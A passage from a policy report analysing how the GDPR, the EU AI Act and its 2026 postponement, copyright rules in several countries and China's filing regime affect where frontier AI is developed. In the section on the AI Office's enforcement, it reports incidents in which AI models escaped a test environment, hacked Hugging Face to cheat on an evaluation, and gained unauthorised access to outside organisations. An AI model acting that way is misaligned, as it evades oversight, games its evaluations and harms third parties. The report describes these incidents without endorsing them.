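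Martin and von Grafenstein acknowledge that the effects studies have measured are mostly small, and that most of the data end around 2021. They also report a case in which the law may have helped. Among 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in machine learning, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organize their data. Eleven rich companies are too few to show that this is common.

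*Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025), another review, funded by Amazon, also describes slower venture investment and uneven costs. Experts told Decarolis and Firullo that the largest lasting expense was working out what the law requires, rather than buying technology to comply with it. If they are right, clearer guidance could remove some of the cost without weakening privacy. Von Grafenstein favours that approach, while Martin would loosen the rules.

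### From small start-ups to frontier laboratories

The best-supported finding is that the GDPR reduced American venture deals in Europe during its first year and a half, probably by between a tenth and a quarter. Weaker evidence suggests that it moved European AI research slightly towards methods that need less data. None of these studies tracked individual companies leaving Europe, so a missing deal could mean that a company never started, found European money instead or registered in Delaware.

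The venture data end in 2019, and the cloud data and Frey's patent data end in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The effect on investors was already fading in 2019, but a law that mattered little to a company sorting customer records might matter more to one training a model on the whole web. These data can't show whether the law's effect later shrank or grew.

Patents are also a poor guide to who can build a large model. A company can own hundreds of AI patents without ever training a large language model. Much of the work of building one is large-scale engineering and computing, and developers often keep the details secret or publish them without a patent.

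The sums of money are also very different. In Jia and colleagues' data, the average European deal was $8.7 million, and half of the deals were below $1 million. The total loss they estimated, $1.58 billion a year, would have paid for about a month of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in early 2026. It was a larger sum by the standards of the time, since Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, was $1 billion. But the loss was spread over roughly a hundred deals a year in 24 countries.

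Even if the number of frontier laboratories were proportional to the number of start-ups that get funding, losing 26% of its deals would have left Europe with three laboratories instead of four. To reduce four to none, the law would need to have stopped exactly the few companies that mattered most. That is possible, because American investors also bring contacts and experience that an ambitious company needs, but a study of average effects can't show that this happened.

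The GDPR created demand for privacy software, because companies needed tools to track personal data and document what they did with it. Several start-ups that sold such tools grew to be worth more than a billion dollars. American firms still came to dominate the market. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research that attributes this to Europe's fragmented market, limited demand, and weak technology and venture capital sectors. Those weaknesses would also make it hard to build a frontier AI laboratory in Europe, with or without the GDPR.

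## The EU AI Act and its postponement in 2026

The AI Act has had little time to cause the EU's lack of frontier developers, though critics often blame it. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its duties on model developers began in August 2025. The duties on high-risk uses haven't begun, because the EU postponed them six days before most were due.

### Risky uses and general-purpose models

The Act regulates most AI by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and allows others, which it calls high-risk, on strict conditions. High-risk uses include helping to choose job applicants, assess students or decide who gets credit, and serving as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a company has to assess the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight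 possible and show that it meets the requirements.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules that apply however people use the models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

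Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control.

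The threshold is about half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 and well under a tenth of what the largest training runs used in 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, most of the best-known Chinese models of 2025 fell below it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Unless it does, the strictest duties apply mainly to American companies, which makes it harder to argue that those duties hold Europe back relative to the United States.

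The high-risk rules have less to do with building models. If a start-up in Berlin builds a recruitment tool on Claude, the start-up has to meet the requirements for recruitment tools. This could discourage people from making AI products in Europe, but it adds nothing to the cost of training a frontier model.

### The same duties in Paris and San Francisco

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law firm Cooley notes that it also applies to AI systems if someone uses their output in the EU. If Mistral moved its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco and kept its European customers, it would keep the same duties. It would also take on a small new one, because model providers based outside the EU have to appoint a representative there.

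The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market. Read literally, it would therefore put no model duties on a Paris laboratory that trained a frontier model and offered it only outside the EU. Few companies would want to give up a market as large as the EU, but the example shows that the Act's duties depend little on where a model is built.

The same duties may still weigh more on a European company, which can't put off entering its home market.

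### Who signed the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how to fulfil them. They published it on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models.

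*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

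Google signed the EU's AI code of practice with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, especially if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

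Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories either.

Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, still have to comply with the Act in some other way. Meta later signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

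Kaplan's claim about deployment is plausible in principle, but GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any releases by May 2026. His claim about development is harder to defend, because Meta has the same duties for a model it releases in Europe whether it trains the model there or in the United States.

### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, estimated that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000.

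The estimates differ so much mainly because the larger one includes a quality management system, the internal procedures that a company needs to keep its products compliant. A study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost up to €330,000 and running it about €71,000 a year. Many makers of medical devices and machinery already have such a system, but a software start-up probably doesn't.

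Neither estimate covers general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for them. A rough calculation can still show how much the developer's size matters. If the extra duties for advanced models took ten specialists at $300,000 a year each, the $3 million total would be less than 0.02% of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure at the early 2026 rate. A team ten times as large would cost less than 0.2%.

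For a developer just above the threshold, $3 million is a much larger share of costs. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours in practice, which would cost about $17 million at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. The ten specialists would add about a sixth to that, although experiments and salaries would make the full cost of developing the model much higher.

The number of specialists is an assumption, but the comparison somewhat supports Arthur Mensch's complaint that European rules favour giants. It also suggests that compliance costs don't stop anyone from competing with Anthropic. A company that can pay for training at Anthropic's scale can easily pay for compliance, and a company below the threshold is normally exempt from the most expensive part.

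The potential fine is larger. The maximum for breaking the model rules is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its early 2026 rate, its maximum fine would be almost $1 billion, or about three weeks of its spending on compute and infrastructure.

### How the EU postponed the high-risk rules

In July 2025, more than a hundred technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML, were pressing for a delay to the AI Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that there was "no stop the clock" and no pause, according to *EU says it will continue rolling out AI legislation on schedule*.

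On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules after all. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had to agree to the delay before August 2026, when most of those rules would otherwise begin. They missed a target in April because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law, Mondaq reports. They reached a political agreement on 7 May and approved the final text in June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July.

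| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the amendment didn't change that either.

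Besides moving dates, the regulation gave some relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees, including simpler documentation and lower caps on fines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, became the main supervisor of products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model.

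### Why the EU postponed them

The official reason for the postponement was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance. Without them, a company selling recruitment software would have had to guess how much testing and documentation was enough.

National governments were also late. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for supervision would be, though the deadline was August 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) gives both delays as reasons why the compliance burden was "heavier than expected".

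Concern about competitiveness had been growing for longer. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the EU listed the Act among the "onerous" barriers to innovation in technology, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes. Missing standards justify waiting until the standards exist, while weak competitiveness would justify changing the rules themselves. The EU mostly waited, and the underlying requirements for risk management, documentation and assessment haven't changed, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out.

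American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the result isn't what American AI laboratories would have asked for. They are mainly subject to the model rules, which stayed on schedule, and the AI Office gained more authority over their products. The delay did benefit American companies that sell software for hiring or credit, along with their European competitors.

Opponents saw the postponement as part of a broader retreat. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, called the Commission's whole package a major rollback of digital protections. People whose job or loan applications go through AI systems will wait another 16 months for the Act's safeguards. Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's other proposals, so, for example, a company that decides its system isn't high-risk still has to register it.

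The postponement does not make it cheaper or easier to train a frontier model in Europe. It may help European companies that use AI in regulated fields, but those companies can buy their models from the United States or China.

### Whether the Act could have caused the gap

Europe was far behind in frontier models well before the Act's duties began, so the cost of complying with them can't have caused the gap. Aleph Alpha, for example, gave up building large general-purpose models in mid-2024, a year before the model rules applied.

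But companies and investors could have reacted to the Act in advance. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, but the proposal covered uses of AI. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations that ended in December 2023. A founder could have worried about regulation of high-risk products from 2021, but could hardly have known about specific duties for large models until 2022 or 2023, when American laboratories already had a long lead.

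If the expected law frightened off investors, European model developers should have lost funding relative to similar companies elsewhere around those dates. That would be very hard to measure, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, and started an investment boom in the United States. A difference-in-differences study would have trouble separating the effect of the boom from that of the law. A similar problem is the main weakness of the research on the GDPR.

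The evidence for an early effect is therefore mostly testimony from companies that want lighter rules. Mensch and his co-founders started Mistral in Paris in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the model rules, so the prospect of regulation didn't deter everyone, but one example isn't enough to tell how many others stayed away.

The postponement may offer a better test of whether the approaching high-risk rules were holding back investment. If they were, European start-ups in fields such as hiring and credit should have started to attract more money after November 2025 than those in fields where the rules didn't change. The effect might be small, because investors know the rules are still coming.

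### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce risks and impose fines. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the AI Office nevertheless prefers to begin with technical discussions.

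The EU AI Office had reason to want stronger powers. In March, an official said that large providers had hesitated to share information, including the required summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The office has few staff for the job, with 36 in its evaluation unit just before the powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

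The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. More than 30 companies around the world received requests, most of which concerned safety and copyright (AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). Such a request comes before any formal investigation and doesn't imply that a company has broken the law.

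By then the Commission had two serious incidents to ask about. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ["EU threatens AI providers with model recalls"]).

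Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), who cites Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

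The Commission had announced no fine or recall by late November. The procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to move from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also asked for more capacity to check what companies say about their own models, because the strictest duties depend largely on self-reporting.

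The incidents also exposed a possible limit of the Act. Constantin reports that some lawyers think its research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the EU can regulate the models that American companies sell in Europe, but not the experiments they run to develop and test new ones. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model already on sale in the EU, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time.

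## Copyright law and the place of training: Japan and the United Kingdom

Copyright law, unlike the AI Act and the GDPR, generally applies based on where a developer makes its copies, so it is the data rule most likely to change where training happens.

### Why the location of the computers matters

Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, almost every country protects foreign authors, but each does so under its own law. A French novelist has French copyright in France and Japanese copyright in Japan, and the two laws can allow different uses of the same book.

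Training a model involves copying works several times. A developer downloads web pages or scans books, stores them, makes cleaned-up versions and loads those into the memory of its chips. If the servers are in Virginia, American law generally determines whether the copies are lawful, even if the authors are British and the engineers work in London.

Selling a trained model in Britain can break British copyright law if the model's parameter file counts as an unlawful copy, or if the model reproduces somebody's work for a British user. Training the model abroad is no defence in the second case. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

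Countries have very different rules on the copies made during training.

| Where the developer makes the copies | Does commercial training need permission? |
|---|---|
| Japan | Usually not |
| Singapore | Not if the developer has lawful access to the works |
| EU | Not unless the rights holder has opted out |
| United States | Depends on "fair use", which courts are still working out |
| United Kingdom | Generally yes |
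| Australia | Generally yes |

### Japan's exception and its limits

Japan has had a copyright exception for computer analysis since 2010. In January 2019, it replaced the original exception with a broader one, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act.

Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose isn't for a person to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Reading a novel counts as enjoyment in this sense, but using a computer to calculate which words tend to follow which doesn't. The article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use. The exception covers companies as well as universities, requires no payment, and gives authors no general right to opt out.

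Japan's copyright exception for AI training doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. In guidance from 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A developer who copies it without paying deprives the owner of a sale. The agency also thought the exception wouldn't cover training a model partly to reproduce the creative expression of particular works, since people would then enjoy that expression. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, and ordinary copyright rules still apply to whatever a model produces.

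Japan's general AI law is light too. Parliament passed it in May 2025, mainly to promote AI research and use. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, and companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law contains no fines.

Singapore adopted a similar copyright exception in 2021. It covers commercial data analysis, and a publisher can't remove it by contract. The developer must have lawful access to the works, so it can't get around a paywall and then rely on the exception.

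### Why Japan has no frontier laboratory

Japanese developers had this freedom years before ChatGPT came out, but none of them is at the frontier. They do build language models, such as tsuzumi 2, which the telecoms company NTT released in October 2025 and designed to run on a single chip. It has 30 billion parameters, while frontier models have trillions.

One reason the exception hasn't helped Japan more is that it gives Japanese companies no advantage over foreign ones. Permissive copyright law makes training data easier to use, but it doesn't give a country data that its competitors lack. Japan's exception covers anyone who copies in Japan, so an American company could use it by renting servers in Osaka. The American company can also copy Japanese websites in the United States and argue that American law allows it.

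Japan was also short of computing power and early public funding, which a copyright exception cannot provide. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the country had a marginal share of the world's AI computing power. The government has since become one of the largest public spenders on sovereign AI, but most of that money came well after the American laboratories had taken the lead.

Japan is therefore good evidence that permissive data rules aren't enough to produce a frontier laboratory. It's much weaker evidence that strict rules do no harm, because Japan might have had even fewer models without Article 30-4. South Korea, a rough comparison, had no specific exception for data analysis in 2025, though its general fair-use clause might cover some training. It still had five models on Stanford's list of notable models that year, but four came from one company, and five models are too few to show that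 copyright made no difference.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The most important British case so far shows how easily training can fall outside a country's copyright law. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in the High Court for using Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022.

Getty had to drop that claim during the trial. It accepted there was no evidence that Stability had trained or developed the model in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The documentation for an early version of Stable Diffusion lists Amazon's data centres in the eastern United States as the place of training. Stability's London headquarters didn't bring the copying under British law.

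Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement. British law also forbids a company to import or distribute an "infringing copy" if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy is infringing (Popple and Acton, 2026). Getty said that Stable Diffusion was such a copy. It argued that making the model's parameters in the UK would have infringed its copyright, so importing them should count as infringement (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

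The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" in this part of the law can be intangible, so a downloaded model could in principle be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's parameters didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

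A week later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics, because they had memorised the words and could repeat them. This differs from the earlier ruling, but the two can be reconciled because the courts applied different laws, and a model's ability to reproduce a lyric word for word is better evidence of a stored copy than a general knowledge of what photographs look like. But if courts often find copies inside language models, training abroad will protect developers less.

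Getty argues that an infringing copy needn't contain an actual copy of the work. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying this point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, according to Tobitt (2025). Getty was due to put the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

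If Getty wins, a developer could train in Virginia and still infringe copyright by distributing the model in Britain. British copyright would work more like the AI Act, and developers would have less to gain by training elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models would face the most legal risk, since British users download the model itself. It's less clear that a company imports anything if its model stays on American servers and people in Britain use it over the internet.

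The appeal won't decide whether training in Britain is lawful. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, Smith had wording added to her order to make clear that the court hadn't ruled on the training claim.

### What the British government has decided

Commercial AI training in the UK still requires a licence for protected works, according to *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The UK has an exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large numbers of works, but it covers only non-commercial research, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014). A university project might qualify, but a company training a product to sell wouldn't.

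The UK government consulted on four options, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists as leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in all cases, introducing a broad exception with no opt-out, and introducing one that rights holders could opt out of. Ministers originally preferred the last option. Most respondents rejected it, according to the government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred that option but didn't choose another.

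Lawyers disagree about how much the government ruled out. Simmons & Simmons think it ruled out a broad exception without an opt-out, while Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) says that all options remain open. From March to the autumn, the government had no proposal for an AI training exception. In August it told petitioners that it would review best practice on disclosing training data. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask who was in charge of the policy. Her letter, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), says the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take.

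Developers' main practical argument is that they can't negotiate with everyone who has ever written something on the web. Anthropic told the government of Australia, which has a similar law, that there is a "long tail" of small rights holders who are hard to find and license individually, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). Developers also say that strict rules will send training, and the investment that comes with it, to other countries.

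Rights holders reply that licensing already works for news, music and publishing, and that an opt-out wrongly puts the burden on creators. A novelist would have to keep track of every company that might copy her books, and she may not know whether any has. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asks for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on, because creators can't enforce their rights or negotiate a price without that information.

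Both sides tend to overstate what British law can do. If an American company copies a British novel in Virginia, the British licence requirement doesn't apply, so keeping the requirement protects the novelist less than it seems to. Abolishing it would mainly let the company do its copying in Britain, and would add few works to those it can already copy. Reform could matter more to British university spin-offs and small companies that want to train models at home, though they can also rent servers abroad.

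The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* calls the economic effect of existing law on text and data mining "uncertain", but says the law could be limiting growth.

### How the EU tries to reach training abroad

The EU adopted its opt-out rule in 2019. Companies may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the reservation has to be machine-readable, such as an instruction in a website's code that prohibits automated collection. A separate exception lets research organisations copy works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

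Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out as a workable compromise but wants a standard way to reserve rights, because developers and authors often can't tell whether an opt-out is valid. He also argues that countries with restrictive rules give up the chance to develop models suited to their own culture and language. This argument is most convincing for undigitised archives, which someone has to scan where they are, and less so for material already on the web, which a foreign developer can copy from abroad.

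On its own, the EU's copyright rule has the same gap as Britain's. A developer that ignores a French newspaper's opt-out and copies its articles in Virginia probably hasn't broken EU copyright law. The AI Act tries to close this gap by requiring model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs. The Act's preamble says this requirement should apply wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from lower copyright standards abroad.

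This may not work. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself, and a developer could argue that a policy of complying with EU copyright law doesn't apply to copying outside that law's scope. The newspaper could sue for infringement over copying in France, but the Act gives it no such claim, so it has to rely on the AI Office to act. If the AI Office's reading is right, though, a developer can't avoid the opt-outs by training outside Europe, so the EU's copyright rules give it little reason to do so.

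### American fair use

Courts in the United States decide whether an unlicensed use is fair by weighing its purpose, the kind of work, how much of the work the user took and the effect on the market for the original. US law has neither Japan's explicit exception nor Britain's general need for a licence.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the use of copyrighted books to train large language models. In a case against Anthropic, one judge found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not. In a case against Meta, the other judge ruled for the company because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

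Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of 500,000 titles. The settlement equals about a month of its computing and infrastructure costs in early 2026. The payment was for piracy, so it isn't the normal price of training data. Buying the same books second-hand at $20 each would have cost $10 million.

These rulings didn't settle the law. In a March brief, the Australian Treasury (2026) counted 81 American lawsuits about AI and copyright. It described the status of fair use in training as "not settled", which contradicted what Anthropic had told it. The same month, the White House said it believed training was lawful but would leave the question to the courts.

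American laboratories took the lead without knowing whether their training was legal, while Japanese ones had a statute that allowed it. Legal certainty about copyright is therefore probably not what a frontier laboratory needs most. A company with enough money can train first and pay for lawyers or a settlement later, though a small start-up might not survive the lawsuit.

### Whether copyright has moved any training

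There is no public evidence that any leading developer has moved a training run or picked a training site because of copyright. Stability used American servers, but that may have been because the United States had far more AI chips to rent.

The closest evidence comes from Australia, where AI companies have said that copyright stops them from training. The government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. Officials preparing the treasurer for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's investment in model development and data centres was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mulling AI Investment, Anthropic Lobbied Australia on Copyright Law*. Australasian Lawyer puts the proposed investment at US$15 billion. In September 2026, OpenAI said the law would have to change before it considered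 training models there, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026).

The same week, Anthropic's first long-term Australian lease became public, though the law hadn't changed. The company plans to use part of a huge data centre project in Queensland. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expected to run Claude there but not to train it unless Australia changes its copyright law. This is consistent with copyright affecting the location of training but not of other computing, since running a finished model doesn't require a new copy of the whole training set.

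But Anthropic might not have trained in Queensland anyway. Both companies had a reason to exaggerate, because they were bargaining with a government that wanted their money. Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, said in The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) that companies probably wouldn't put much effort into training models in Australia. He thinks they want a legal precedent that other countries will follow, and that Australia is "quite a cheap place to lobby for change".

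The dispute is also only partly about access to Australian works. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the books, music and journalism in question already train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Dean Ormston, head of the Australian music licensing body APRA AMCOS, told Information Age that he wants training to happen in Australia if companies pay for licences. Leaked government proposals from September would let companies train by default once they had made deals with enough rights holders, and creators would have to protect their work digitally to opt out. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) reports that in December a parliamentary committee backed payment for creators.

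Japan's copyright law already gives developers more freedom to train AI models than Australia is considering, and Anthropic opened an office in Tokyo before it opened one in Sydney. There is no public sign that the company has moved the training of its best models to Japan.

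## China's own rules on generative AI

Chinese developers stay within months of the best American models, although they need the internet regulator's acceptance before they can offer a chatbot to the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, writes that China has had the world's "most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for four years. Japan, by contrast, has permissive data rules but no frontier laboratory.

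### Getting a chatbot accepted

China's main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or spreads false information, among many other things. If it produces illegal content anyway, the provider must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

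Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, this requirement covers all typical public chatbots and image generators. The 2024 article, by Bit Wise, is based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

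The company first files a description of its algorithm, which is largely a formality. The second filing, for the model itself, is much harder. The company submits its own safety assessment, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords, and gives officials accounts so they can try the model before launch. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. The CAC doesn't publish what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content control is the top priority.

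A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register with its local regulator.

Since September 2025, China has also required providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, largely because of labelling. In November Apple added a page where developers submit declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

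### Training data

The interim measures require lawful sources, respect for intellectual property and, unless another law provides an exception, consent for personal information. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical requirements for some of these duties and has been in force since November 2025.

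Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the developer must check a sample and skip the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% have to pass. The developer then tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to age discrimination. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of these risks. The model can't refuse every sensitive question, because the standard also calls for at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system.

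These checks take little work compared with training a large model. One person spending a minute on each item could check 4,000 in under two weeks. Getting consent for personal information would be far harder. China's privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, has no general equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests", though it allows reasonable use of information that people have already made public. Read literally, the standard's consent requirement is therefore stricter than what European regulators accepted from Meta. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are in such a competitive industry. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft the standard, so they presumably found its requirements acceptable.

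The privacy law also restricts sending personal data abroad. Jernite, Chen and colleagues report in *China's AI Policies* that the government relaxed this restriction in 2024 by raising the exemption from 10,000 people a year to 100,000, except for sensitive data. The restriction is mainly a problem for foreign companies that want to train on their Chinese users' data, because Chinese laboratories training at home have little reason to send that data abroad.

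### More than a thousand filings

The number of accepted services has grown quickly (Cui, 2025; MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026; Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

| Date | Generative AI services filed (total) |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
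| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Another 955 apps and functions that rely on a filed model had registered locally by the end of October. New filings also became more frequent during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports 48 in January and February, and there were 133 in September and October.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so the totals don't show how many companies are waiting or have given up. It doesn't publish approval times either. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor, estimates that a model filing takes three to six months. AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* estimates that the easier algorithm filing takes about 40 working days.

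The filing requirement probably holds up new products more than each new model. A wait of three to six months would be a large part of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, but new versions of a model don't seem to wait that long. Chinese developers update their models constantly, yet only one service changed its filing details in September and October 2026. Under the national standard, companies are to reassess a model themselves after an important update.

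### Who escapes the burden

The interim measures exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can train a model, experiment on it and let its own engineers use it without a filing. Bit Wise reports that the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which only about 45% had completed the filing process. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to launch them.

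The exemption is limited in practice because a company can't easily change its training data after training. A company that plans to launch a chatbot later has to consider the data rules from the start.

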